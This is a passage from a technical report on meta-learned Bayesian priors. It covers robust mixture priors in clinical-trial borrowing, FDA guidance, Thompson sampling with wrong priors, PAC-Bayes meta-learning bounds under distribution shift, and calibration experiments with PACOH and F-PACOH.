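A mixture prior provides the benefit of heavy tails while leaving the learned prior almost unchanged for ordinary tasks. For example, the mixture could put 80% of its weight on N(0, 1) and 20% on N(0, 100), which has a standard deviation of 10. The second component represents the possibility that the earlier tasks are irrelevant.

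After a measurement z, each component's weight is proportional to its prior weight times its prior predictive density at z. With the noise variance included, those densities are N(0, 2) and N(0, 101). At z = 5 they are 0.00054 and 0.035. Multiplying by the prior weights, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.00044 and 0.0070, so the first component's weight falls from 80% to 0.00044/0.00744, or about 6%.

| Measurement | Weight left on N(0, 1) | Estimate from the mixture | Estimate from N(0, 1) alone |
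|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 76% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 36% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6% | 4.8 | 2.5 |

For a task at μ = 5, the mixture's 95% interval after one measurement (from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of the posterior) covers μ 91% of the time, compared with 1% for the interval from the original prior. When the measurement is near zero, the mixture's interval is barely wider than the original one.

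Coverage is lowest for intermediate tasks, falling to about 77% for means around 2.6. These tasks are unusual enough for the prior to mislead, but their measurements often don't show that they are unusual. A measurement of 4 gives an interval from 0.9 to 5.7, which is wider than the interval you would get by ignoring the prior. The extra width is reasonable because such a measurement leaves the analyst unsure which component applies.

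### Borrowing in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have the most practical experience with this problem. A trial in children or a rare disease may recruit only a few dozen patients, so its designers use data from earlier trials as a prior, which they call borrowing. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, found 218 methods for borrowing across populations in 159 papers. Of the 184 Bayesian methods, 164 borrow less when the old and new data disagree.

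Clinical trials have already used one of these methods, the robust mixture. Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues (2026), in *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, mention a phase 3 asthma trial that borrowed data from its predecessor and a phase 2 lung fibrosis trial that added earlier data to its control group. They propose the same approach for animal studies of cancer risk, where borrowing control data would reduce the number of animals needed.

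Anyone who uses a robust mixture has to choose the weight and width of its second component, and statisticians disagree about how. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2025) simulated small trials that borrow from 15 earlier patients. A common default for the second component is a normal distribution centred on the earlier trial's mean and worth one patient's data. With this default, the type I error rate (the share of trials of a useless treatment that end in success) rises towards 100% as the old data become more misleading. This is the tail problem again, because the first component loses almost all its weight in the posterior, but the second is still normal, so its effect on the estimate grows without limit.

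Making the second component extremely wide can increase the weight left on the first. If N(0, 1,000,000) replaces N(0, 100) in the running example, a measurement of 5 leaves 85% of the weight on N(0, 1), up from 6%. The wide component spreads its probability so thinly that very little falls near any particular measurement, including 5. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Weru and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate width, with a second component that is either heavy-tailed or centred on the new data. Centring it on the new data uses those data twice and produces a posterior with two peaks more often than the heavy-tailed option does.

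Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, answer that the paradox arises only if the weight stays fixed while the width grows. When the second component is wide, the mixture's behaviour depends on the prior odds on the learned component multiplied by R, where R is the standard deviation that the wide component predicts for the data divided by the one that the learned component predicts. An analyst who increases R can therefore reduce the odds by the same factor. In the running example, cutting the weight on N(0, 1) from 80% to about 4% almost exactly restores the original behaviour with the extremely wide component.

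The simulated trial had 150 treated patients, 50 controls and earlier control data worth 100 patients, with a nominal error rate of 5%. When the earlier and new control data were in extreme conflict, the type I error rate was 99% with the default component and 6% with a much wider component and a matching weight.

That improvement matters less than it sounds, because the extreme conflict was 50 standard deviations of an individual patient's outcome, which anyone would notice without a formula. Among conflicts of up to 5 standard deviations, the worst error rate was about 17% for every matched pair of weight and width. The benefit was that power (the chance of detecting a treatment that works) rose from 60% to 80% when the old and new data agreed. Moderate conflict is the hard case, as in the running example, and neither proposal solves it.

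Weru and colleagues found that borrowing helps much more when such conflict can be ruled out in advance. If the old and new control means could differ by at most 0.1 standard deviations, borrowing gained up to 9.8% in power over a test with the same maximum error rate. If they could differ by as much as 0.5 standard deviations, the gain was at most 0.8%.

The dispute also affects what the weight means. Menssen and colleagues treat the weight on the second component as the degree of scepticism about the old data. But if weights of 80% and 4% on the learned prior can produce the same inferences, neither weight is by itself the probability that the old data are relevant. Ratta and colleagues suggest asking clinicians which result would leave them evenly split on whether the old data apply, then solving for the weight. For the 80/20 mixture above, that result is 3.7. This question seems better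 because it concerns something a clinician could observe.

### What the FDA asks of trial designers

*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* is a nonbinding draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued for comment in January 2026. One of its examples is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the agency approved in 2022 after a phase 3 trial whose main analysis borrowed data from a phase 2 trial.

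The FDA defines prior-data conflict as data that are "notably inconsistent with the prior distribution". It asks companies that borrow to do the following:

- justify the relevance of the old data, including any evidence that points against the treatment, and fix the prior before the trial
- simulate the trial under all plausible degrees of conflict, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new population
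- plan further analyses with different priors, for example with more or less borrowing
- report after the trial how far the data conflicted with the prior, and what the results would have been with other degrees of borrowing.

It also warns about a prior that is too narrow. Results from a large adult trial, used at full strength, could meet the criteria for success in children before any child enrolled, and could outweigh whatever the children's trial found. The agency often suggests keeping the prior centred near the adult result but widening it. For mixtures, it says the weight can be read as the probability that a source applies, a reading that Ratta and colleagues dispute. It acknowledges that choosing the weight is the main difficulty, and recommends no particular value.

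If a company and the FDA agree, a trial's designers can report accuracy averaged over a prior, such as average coverage, instead of controlling the type I error rate at a fixed level. The simulations should then draw the true effects from several plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, while the analysis keeps its own prior. This tests how the analysis performs when tasks do not come from its prior, a case that simulation-based calibration leaves out. Ji (2026) notes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that the biostatistician Frank Harrell opposes any tie between Bayesian decisions and type I error rates, because decision-makers need the probability that the drug works. But a wrong prior can make that probability misleading, so the simulations matter more when the error rate is dropped.

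### When the learner chooses its own data

In the examples so far, the learner gets measurements regardless of its prior. But a learner that chooses its own actions may never get the data that would correct its prior, because a prior that wrongly rates an action as poor leads the learner to avoid it.

Simchowitz and colleagues bound the cost for Thompson sampling, a standard method for repeated choices. At each step the method draws one possible set of mean rewards from the posterior, takes the action that is best under that draw, observes the reward and updates. If the tasks come from one distribution and the learner uses another as its prior, then

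expected reward lost ≤ 2H² · TV · B.

- H is the number of choices in a task, such as the number of articles the website shows one user.
- TV is the total variation distance between the true task distribution and the learner's prior, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1.
- B is the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of the best and worst actions in a task.

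The loss is relative to Thompson sampling with the correct prior, which itself makes mistakes while it learns. The bound comes from comparing the versions with the correct and wrong priors on the same history. At any step, their posteriors differ by at most 2 · TV on average, so they choose differently with probability at most 2 · TV. Over H steps, the chance that they ever diverge is at most 2H · TV. If they do, the loss is at most B per step, or HB in total. Multiplying that chance by the maximum loss gives the bound, 2H²B · TV.

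With ten choices, B = 1 and a distance of 0.001, the expected loss is at most 0.2, which is a useful guarantee because the maximum possible loss is 10. With 100 choices and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 200 but the maximum possible loss is 100, so the bound is vacuous. In general, the bound for H choices is informative only if the distance is below 1/(2H). In the running example, the mismatch between N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) reduced average coverage to 78%. The distance between those two distributions is about 0.32, so with bounded rewards the bound is vacuous even for two choices.

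The guarantee also holds only on average over tasks. An average loss of 0.2 could mean losing all 10 on one task in 50 and nothing on the others. The guarantee can still apply when the prior excludes some tasks, because a prior that excludes 1% of tasks may be only 0.01 away from the true distribution, but the whole loss could fall on that 1%.

The bound is tight in the worst case. For long tasks with far more actions than choices, and a TV distance much smaller than 1/H, Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors with rewards between 0 and 1 for which the loss is about H² · TV/2. No general bound can therefore grow more slowly than H² or improve on theirs by more than a factor of about four. The loss may be much smaller for particular priors, and the paper leaves open whether the H² is avoidable for independent normal priors. The growth with H is consistent with eventual recovery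 from a wrong prior, because over very long tasks the bound becomes vacuous and the argument from a grain of truth applies instead.

More earlier tasks reduce the distance (TV), but slowly. For yes-or-no rewards whose probabilities follow beta distributions (a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1), the number of earlier tasks needed for the paper's guarantee grows with 1/TV². If tasks become twice as long, keeping the same bound on the loss requires cutting the distance to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many earlier tasks.

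The learner also has to estimate the right features of the prior. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated tasks with ten choices among six actions whose rewards were correlated. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, a learner that estimated both the means and the correlations performed nearly as well as one given the correct prior. A learner that estimated only the means and assumed no correlation levelled off at a much lower level of performance.

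## What do PAC-Bayes bounds for meta-learning guarantee about a new task?

The guarantee from Simchowitz and colleagues is weaker the further the learned prior is from the true task distribution, and nobody knows that distance for an unfamiliar task. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is "probably approximately correct") avoid part of this problem. They limit how much worse a learner does on new data than on its training data, and the single-task version holds however wrong the prior is.

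### One task, any prior

David McAllester proved the original bound in 1999. Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, use the following version. A learner has m independent examples of a task and a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It starts with a prior P over possible models. After seeing the examples it chooses another distribution Q, and it predicts by drawing a model from Q at random. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, for every choice of Q,

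true loss ≤ training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) + log m + 2)/(2m − 1)).

The true loss is the average loss on new examples of the same task, and KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from the prior P. Q is called the posterior, although it need not come from Bayes' rule.

The only condition on the prior is that the learner fixes it before seeing the task's examples. A prior learned from other tasks meets that condition even if those tasks were nothing like this one. The proof of a slightly simpler version of the bound, which *PACOH* (Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) builds on, shows why in three steps.

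1. Take one fixed model. Its training loss is an average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1, so it rarely strays far from the true loss. Precisely, for any β > 0 chosen in advance, the average of exp(β × (true loss − training loss)) over possible datasets is at most exp(β²/8m).
2. Draw the model from P instead. P doesn't depend on the data, so the same limit holds after averaging over P. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the dataset is one for which the average over P is at most exp(β²/8m)/δ.
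3. Switch from P to Q. For any function f, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. Setting f to β × (true loss − training loss) and dividing by β gives a gap of at most (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/β + β/8m.

The bound does not require the new task to resemble earlier ones. Resemblance affects the bound only through the size of the KL term. The table uses the bound above with δ = 0.05.

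| KL(Q‖P) | Maximum gap, 100 examples | Maximum gap, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 1.03 | 0.33 |

A loss can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.03 on the gap is vacuous. On a task unlike those used to learn the prior, the guarantee still holds but may be uninformative. The KL term can also grow quickly with distance from the prior. If P and Q are normal distributions over a model's weights with unit variance, KL(Q‖P) is half the squared distance between their means, so making that distance ten times as large makes the KL a hundred times as large.

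A learner can keep the KL small by staying near the prior, but then its training loss is high. With the prior that excludes means above 3, 100 measurements from the task with a true mean of 5 gave a narrow but wrong interval just below 3. If the loss is 1 when a prediction misses a measurement by more than 1, and 0 otherwise, predicting 3 gives a training loss of about 0.84, against 0.32 for predicting 5, and the bound is about 1.15. Because the loss can't exceed 1, this bound guarantees nothing, but unlike the interval, it isn't misleading.

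The bound covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training examples, so it fails under within-task shift. It therefore does not cover the Alzheimer's predictions far from a patient's observed points.

### Hyperpriors and hyperposteriors

The single-task bound requires labelled data from the new task. Meta-learning bounds apply before any data from new tasks arrive, and they concern how well a learned prior will do on those tasks.

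Pentina and Lampert's main idea was to treat the prior as unknown. The learner starts with a hyperprior 𝒫, a distribution over possible priors, and uses data from n earlier tasks to update it to a hyperposterior 𝒬. In the running example the possible priors are N(0, τ²), so the hyperprior is a distribution over τ², and the learner uses the earlier tasks to infer which values of τ² are plausible. On a new task, the learner draws a prior from the hyperposterior and updates it with that task's data. The transfer error is the resulting loss, averaged over new tasks, their datasets and the random draws.

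With m examples per task, Pentina and Lampert's bound is

transfer error ≤ average training loss + (1/√n + 1/(n√m)) × KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + (1/√m) × average KL(Qᵢ‖P) + c.

The environment-level term, KL(𝒬‖𝒫), measures how closely the learner fitted its choice of prior to the training tasks, and its contribution disappears as the number of tasks grows. The task-level term, the average of KL(Qᵢ‖P), measures how far the training tasks' posteriors moved from the shared prior on average, and its contribution disappears as the data per task grow. The remainder c depends only on n, m and δ and shrinks as both n and m grow.

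Amit and Meir tightened this bound by applying the single-task bound to each training task separately. This puts the KL terms inside square roots, which helps when they are large, and uses each task's own sample size instead of a harmonic mean over all tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues return to a sum without square roots, but add two constants, λ and β, that the analyst fixes in advance. The table compares the largest gap that each bound allows between transfer error and training loss, again with δ = 0.05. The first column gives the value of each KL term, which is the same for both.

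| KL terms, tasks, examples per task | Pentina and Lampert | Amit and Meir | PACOH, λ = √n, β = √m | PACOH, λ = n, β = m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2; 100; 100 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 2; 10,000; 100 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 50; 1,000; 1,000 | 3.29 | 0.42 | 3.27 | 0.44 |

Rothfuss and colleagues describe their bound as much tighter than Amit and Meir's for most practical cases. In these examples, it is tighter only with 10,000 tasks, where Amit and Meir's bound is looser because KL(𝒬‖𝒫) stays in every task's term regardless of the number of tasks. None of the bounds is tightest in every example. With KL terms of 50, which is small for a neural network, even a million data points in total leave a gap of about 0.4.

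PACOH has two other advantages that matter more here. Its theorem covers unbounded losses such as log loss, provided that their deviations have tails no heavier than a gamma distribution's. It also gives a formula for the hyperposterior that minimises the bound when the base learner is optimal too:

𝒬*(P) ∝ 𝒫(P) × exp( λ/(nβ + λ) × Σ log Z(Sᵢ, P) ).

With log loss and β = m, Z(Sᵢ, P) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that prior P gives to task i's data. Ordinary Bayesian inference about the prior would use the same formula with a weight of 1 in front of the sum. With λ = n and β = m, PACOH's weight is 1/(m + 1). In the running example, 1,000 earlier tasks with one measurement each therefore count as 500 would in ordinary Bayesian inference. With 100 measurements each, they count as about ten. The hyperposterior is thus much less concentrated on any one prior than it would be in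 ordinary Bayesian inference, which is a sensible precaution when tasks are few. The formula also lets the learner adjust the prior without solving every training task again each time. The next section covers Rothfuss and colleagues' tests of the resulting models' calibration.

### Faster rates

The gap in these bounds shrinks with the square root of the sample size even when the training loss is zero. Fast-rate bounds improve on this for small losses. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, prove versions for tasks with unequal amounts of data. For a single task, their bound becomes

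m × kl(training loss | true loss) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ),

where kl(q|p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). With 100 examples, a KL of 2 and a training loss of zero, the true loss is at most 0.08, compared with 0.24 from the earlier bound. Even with a KL of 200 the limit is 0.87, so a perfect fit on an alien task still carries a little information. At a training loss of 0.3 the improvement is much smaller, from 0.54 to 0.50 for a KL of 2.

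Their experiments show the same pattern. When they split the CIFAR-10 image dataset into tasks with three of its ten classes each, the bound on the average error fell from 0.307 to 0.270. On CIFAR-100, where training errors were larger, it fell only from 0.595 to 0.591. These figures are for the training tasks. For a new task, the bound needs an extra term because the learner has seen only some of the environment's tasks.

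Zakerinia and Lampert also point out that when tasks differ in size, the average loss can either count every task equally or weight tasks by their number of examples. A company that weights customers by their data could report a low bound while its newest customers, who have the least data, get poor predictions. The equally weighted average is therefore the relevant one for few-shot learning.

### One environment, and the average task

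All these meta-learning guarantees assume that the training tasks and the new task are independent draws from the same environment. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives a related family of bounds, based on how much the learned parameters depend on the training data. The fastest of these shrink in proportion to 1/(nm), but they also cover only new tasks from the training environment, so the faster rates don't extend the guarantee to tasks from outside it.

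Training tasks may not be independent even when new tasks come from the same distribution. For example, miniImageNet's training tasks all draw on the same 64 classes. If those classes are the real independent units, 1/√n is 0.125, rather than the 0.01 we would get by counting 10,000 training tasks.

The guarantee also covers only the average loss over new tasks. If the transfer error is at most 0.1, at most a fifth of tasks can have a loss above 0.5, since otherwise the average would be higher, but the bound doesn't identify which tasks these are. In the running example, failing completely on every task whose mean is at least 4 from zero would add only 0.00006 to the transfer error, however many training tasks the learner had seen.

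With labelled data from the new task, a learner can get a guarantee for that task by meta-training first and then applying the single-task bound with its learned prior. This bound holds whether the task is rare or common. But few-shot learners have little labelled data from the new task, so the bound is useful only if the KL divergence between the posterior and the learned prior is small.

Earlier tasks may help little with a new task even when it comes from the same environment. Konobeev, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning*, cite a worst-case result by Lucas and colleagues for linear regression with d unknown weights per task. When the weight vectors lie in a ball of radius 1, the limit on accuracy counts each earlier example as only 1/2ᵈ of an example from the new task. With ten weights, it takes about a thousand earlier examples to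 replace one new one. In the worst environments, the tasks have nothing in common, and the best meta-learner does no better than a learner that ignores the other tasks. Konobeev and colleagues avoid this worst case by assuming that task weights follow a normal distribution with a known covariance. They then find the lowest possible transfer risk up to a constant factor, along with a method that reaches it. However, a novel task may violate their assumption about the environment.

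### When the task distribution shifts

Suppose the training tasks come from a distribution g and the new tasks from g′. Write L(t) for the learner's expected loss on task t, which is between 0 and 1. The change in average loss is

∫ L(t) g′(t) dt − ∫ L(t) g(t) dt = ∫ L(t) (g′(t) − g(t)) dt.

The right-hand side is largest when L(t) is 1 wherever g′ is above g and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the total variation distance between g and g′. So

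transfer error on new tasks ≤ bound for the training environment + TV(g, g′).

For a shift from N(0, 1) to N(0, 4), the distance is 0.32, which would raise a bound of 0.27 to 0.59. The actual loss often increases much less. Suppose 10% of a health authority's old hospitals but 60% of its new ones are in poor districts, and its model has a loss of 0.4 in those districts and 0.1 elsewhere. The average loss then rises by 0.15, from 0.13 to 0.28, although the distance is 0.5. The loss rises by the full distance only if the model fails completely on the tasks that became more common and never fails on the ones that became rarer.

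Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, derived bounds for this setting that use D, the KL divergence from the old environment's data distribution to the new environment's. When losses are between 0 and 1 and all the training tasks come from the old environment, the shift adds at most √(D/2) to their bound. The table shows this term for large datasets, which reveal each task almost exactly. A and B are two kinds of task that data can tell apart.

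| Training tasks | New tasks | Total variation distance | √(D/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(0, 4) | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| N(0, 4) | N(0, 1) | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| A only | half A, half B | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| half A, half B | A only | 0.50 | infinite |

The last two rows show that the KL term is a poor measure of novelty. It is finite when half the new tasks are of a kind the learner never saw, but infinite when the learner saw every kind of new task plus some irrelevant ones. Jose and colleagues exclude the infinite case by assumption. For losses between 0 and 1, the simpler total variation bound is at least as tight, because √(D/2) is never smaller than the total variation distance. The KL version is useful mainly for unbounded losses with light tails, where the total variation argument fails.

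Neither penalty shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, because the distance between g and g′ depends only on those two distributions. With enough tasks drawn from g, the learner can estimate g to any precision, but those tasks give no information about g′ without an assumption that links the two distributions. The learner would see the same training data and learn the same prior whatever g′ was.

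Data from the new environment help. Jose and colleagues let the learner train on both environments and give the old one weight α, which also multiplies the KL term by α. Lowering α reduces the effect of the shift on the bound but makes the learner rely more on the few new tasks, which increases its sampling error. Their PAC-Bayes bound cannot be calculated in practice because it contains the ratio of each training task's probability in the two environments, which is unknown.

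*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about persistence and extends the analysis to reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses actions to earn rewards. Liu criticises the total variation bound of Simchowitz and colleagues for treating the environment as a black box. Liu's bound splits the mismatch into changes in the starting state, the effects of actions and the rewards, so an engineer who knows that only the rewards changed can set the other two parts to zero.

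The split is informative, but small divergences can still make the bound vacuous. The divergence limit is the largest divergence at any single step multiplied by the number of steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous once this product reaches ½, which happens over 100 steps if the largest divergence is 0.005.

Liu also analyses training on a broad range of tasks for use on a narrow subset, where the KL divergence can be infinite. A different bound avoids the KL divergence but divides by the number of training tasks that match the target. Adding unrelated tasks can therefore make the bound worse. A bound can get looser while the loss falls, so this doesn't prove that broad training hurts.

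The same caution applies to the terms that never vanish. With 100 measurements in the running example, coverage at μ = 5 recovers to 92%, even though the environments are as far apart as before. The penalty for that distance remains because the bound doesn't account for how the new task's data can correct the prior.

### From loss to calibration

A bound on the error rate guarantees almost nothing about calibration, because the error rate doesn't depend on how confident the classifier is in its answers. A classifier that gets 90% of a new task's examples right has a 10% error rate whether it reports 90% confidence on every example, which is calibrated, or 99.99%, which is overconfident.

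Log loss and the Brier score do depend on the stated probabilities, and both split into calibration and refinement. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg showed in 1983 that proper scores in general have this structure, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, divide the refinement part further. For log loss,

expected log loss = calibration error + information lost + irreducible uncertainty.

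The calibration error is the average KL divergence of the outcome frequencies from the model's predicted probabilities, where the frequencies are measured over cases that receive the same prediction. The information lost is what the inputs reveal about the outcome but the model's output omits. The irreducible uncertainty is what would remain even with the best use of the inputs. Expected log loss is the sum of these three terms, and with a finite set of labels none of them can be negative, so an upper bound on expected log loss is also an upper bound on calibration error. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) uses the same reasoning to show that the Brier score is an upper bound on its own calibration error.

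This bound on average log loss is better than a guarantee of average coverage in one respect, because it also limits the average calibration error within tasks. Those errors are never negative, so they can't cancel across tasks the way coverage errors can when intervals are too wide on ordinary tasks and too narrow on unusual ones. The bound also applies to the Bayesian prediction averaged over Q, since its log loss is never higher than the expected log loss of a model drawn at random from Q.

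The bound doesn't distinguish loss caused by miscalibration from loss caused by the task's difficulty. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common inputs, where the outcome occurs 90% of the time for one and 10% for the other. A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is nearly the same as that of an overconfident model that predicts 99.9% and 0.1%.

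| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Information lost | Irreducible uncertainty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for both inputs | 0 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 0.37 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Both models are consistent with a PAC-Bayes guarantee that log loss is at most 0.7. Subtracting the irreducible uncertainty from the bound would give a tighter limit on calibration error, but nobody knows the irreducible uncertainty on a novel task.

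By Pinsker's inequality, if the log loss on a task with two outcomes is at most L, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency is at most √(L/2). This guarantees a gap of at most ten percentage points only when the log loss is 0.02 or less. Few novel tasks are easy enough for a loss that low, and calibration is hardly a concern on those tasks.

*PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (2024) takes a more direct approach by bounding the difference between a classifier's expected calibration error on its training data and on new data from the same distribution. Calibration error is harder to bound than a loss because measuring it takes many examples in each bin, while a loss can be measured on one example. The bound also requires labelled examples of the task in question, and a few-shot learner has only a few. PAC prediction sets, which a later section covers,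 instead guarantee how often a set of answers contains the right one.

A shift in the task distribution weakens the indirect guarantee further. The total variation argument needs a bounded loss, and log loss is unbounded. If a model never assigns a probability below 0.001, its log loss is at most 6.9, and the penalty is 6.9 times the total variation distance, or about 2.2 for the shift from N(0, 1) to N(0, 4). A model that assigns 50% to both outcomes has a log loss of 0.69 on any task, so a bound with a penalty of 2.2 puts no useful limit on calibration error.

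## How do meta-learned priors perform in experiments on unfamiliar tasks?

PAC-Bayes bounds put no useful limit on calibration error for a novel task, so the evidence must come from experiments. Researchers have measured the calibration of meta-learned priors since at least 2019, mostly on new tasks from the training distribution. Tests outside that distribution, including two from 2025 and 2026, mostly change the inputs but not the task.

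### New tasks from the training distribution

Rothfuss and colleagues tested PACOH, whose bound the previous section covered, with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. For each model, they compared a prior learned from earlier tasks with a generic one. The table gives the calibration error on new tasks, which is the gap between the probability a model assigns to a range of outcomes and the share of outcomes that fall in that range.

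| Tasks | GP, generic prior | GP, PACOH | Network, generic prior | Network, PACOH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.046 |
| Calibration sessions of an X-ray laser | 0.135 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.027 |
| Temperature sensors in one building | 0.119 | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Intensive-care patients, coma score | 0.268 | 0.262 | 0.277 | 0.267 |
| Intensive-care patients, red-cell share of blood | 0.277 | 0.296 | 0.307 | 0.302 |

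The learned prior helped most with the laser and the sensors, where the tasks are very similar. It made little difference for the patients, who vary more. For the blood measurements, PACOH reduced the GP's typical prediction error by 15% but slightly increased its calibration error, so a learned prior can improve predictions without improving uncertainty estimates.

Other meta-learners were often worse calibrated than the generic Bayesian network, which used no meta-learning. Neural processes, which are networks that turn a task's examples directly into predictions, had a higher calibration error in all five environments, and a Bayesian version of MAML did in four. Some of these gaps are within the variation between runs, but the larger ones show that a learned prior can harm calibration even when the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

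More data from the new task doesn't always improve calibration either. In *Meta-Learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation*, Iwata and Kumagai (2023) used climate maps in which each task was a different 100 km square of North America. They split the squares at random into training, validation and test tasks. Increasing the number of examples per task from 10 to 30 reduced a standard meta-learned GP's mean squared error from 0.229 to 0.064, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose slightly, from 0.139 to 0.144.

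Their remedy adds a second step, which uses the task's own examples to adjust the stated probabilities. They train both steps together so that the adjusted probabilities match outcomes on held-out examples. With 30 examples, this lowered the ECE to 0.086. The adjustment made almost no difference on exam scores from different schools, where the standard method's ECE was already 0.060. It reuses the examples the GP has learned from, which usually risks overfitting. But on the climate maps, setting some examples aside for the adjustment gave worse results, because so few remained for learning the task.

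Two image benchmarks are harder to classify as inside or outside the training distribution. For Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters, Rothfuss and colleagues trained on 30 alphabets and tested on 20 others. Each task was to tell five letters apart after seeing five examples of each. PACOH reduced the Bayesian network's calibration error from 0.135 to 0.091 and raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 88.5%. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2019), in *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference*, tested a Bayesian version of MAML on 15,504 miniImageNet tasks, where it had a lower expected calibration error than the other meta-learners they compared. But those tasks are all the possible ways to choose five of the same 20 test classes, so the evidence covers only 20 new classes.

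Both benchmarks use separate classes for training and testing, so by Setlur and colleagues' argument, their test tasks fall outside the training distribution. However, neither benchmark measures how much the two sets of classes differ, and the test classes were not chosen to be unusual.

These experiments cannot show how a prior behaves on excluded or shifted tasks, and they include too few rare tasks to change their averages noticeably. Iwata and Kumagai state that their training objective improves performance on new tasks when those tasks have the same distribution as the training tasks.

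### Restoring uncertainty where earlier tasks had no data

Even on tasks from the training distribution, PACOH can be badly overconfident at some inputs. In *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, also from 2021, Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues trained a simplified version of PACOH on ten one-dimensional functions with ten measurements each. On new functions of the same kind, its 95% intervals were narrow everywhere, even far from any measurement, and the true function lay mostly outside them. A generic GP's intervals were too wide.

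They blame the hyperprior, the starting distribution over possible priors. PACOH's hyperprior favours small values of the prior's parameters, which here are the weights of the neural networks that define the GP. It is hard to tell how favouring small weights affects interval width at an input where no earlier task had data.

Their method, F-PACOH, puts the hyperprior on the function's values instead. It uses a generic GP with wide uncertainty as a reference.

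1. For each training task, pick some of the inputs at which the task has data, plus random inputs from the whole allowed range.
2. Compute the joint distribution of the function's values at those inputs, once under the learned prior and once under the reference GP.
3. Calculate the KL divergence of the learned prior from the reference. For two GPs, this has an exact formula.
4. Adjust the learned prior to make the task's data more probable while keeping the KL divergence small. With n tasks and T measurements per task, the KL divergence has weight 1/√n + 1/(nT), and the log-probability of the data has weight 1/T.

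At an input where both distributions have the same mean and the reference has a standard deviation of 1, a learned prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a KL divergence of 1.81. The divergence is only 0.32 if the learned prior's standard deviation is 0.5. A narrow prior can make up for its larger penalty by fitting earlier tasks better, but only where those tasks had data. Elsewhere, the learned prior moves back towards the reference, so the uncertainty returns. The weight of the KL term falls from 0.33 with ten tasks of ten measurements each to 0.03 with 1,000 such tasks.

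In the one-dimensional test, F-PACOH's intervals had close to their stated coverage at all confidence levels, with either one or eight measurements of the new function. The method uses random points, which cover a high-dimensional space poorly. Its developers therefore don't expect it to work well with more than about 50 input dimensions, which rules out raw images.

F-PACOH also protects mainly against overconfidence at unfamiliar inputs. If a new task has unusual values at inputs where the earlier tasks had plenty of data, the learned prior there is still narrow and centred on the old values. The same problem arises when a new task has a mean of 5 but the learned prior for the mean is N(0, 1).

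The gains were clearest in Bayesian optimisation, a search for the input that maximises a function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. The algorithm in these tests next measures the function where the upper end of the model's uncertainty range is highest. If the model is overconfident, the algorithm may never measure near the true optimum, just as a wrong prior can make a learner avoid a good action.

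Rothfuss and colleagues compared PACOH, F-PACOH and other methods on three families of synthetic functions and three problems of tuning machine-learning algorithms for different datasets. PACOH found fairly good solutions within a few steps and then stopped improving. F-PACOH also started quickly but kept improving, and ended with better solutions than every other method on all six problems.

In a harder version, the learner started with no earlier tasks and optimised ten functions in sequence, with 20 measurements of each. Most other meta-learners did not consistently beat a generic GP, while F-PACOH improved with experience. The new functions again came from the training distribution, so these results suggest that F-PACOH works on unfamiliar inputs but don't test it on unfamiliar tasks.

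### Unfamiliar inputs: corrupted images and later years

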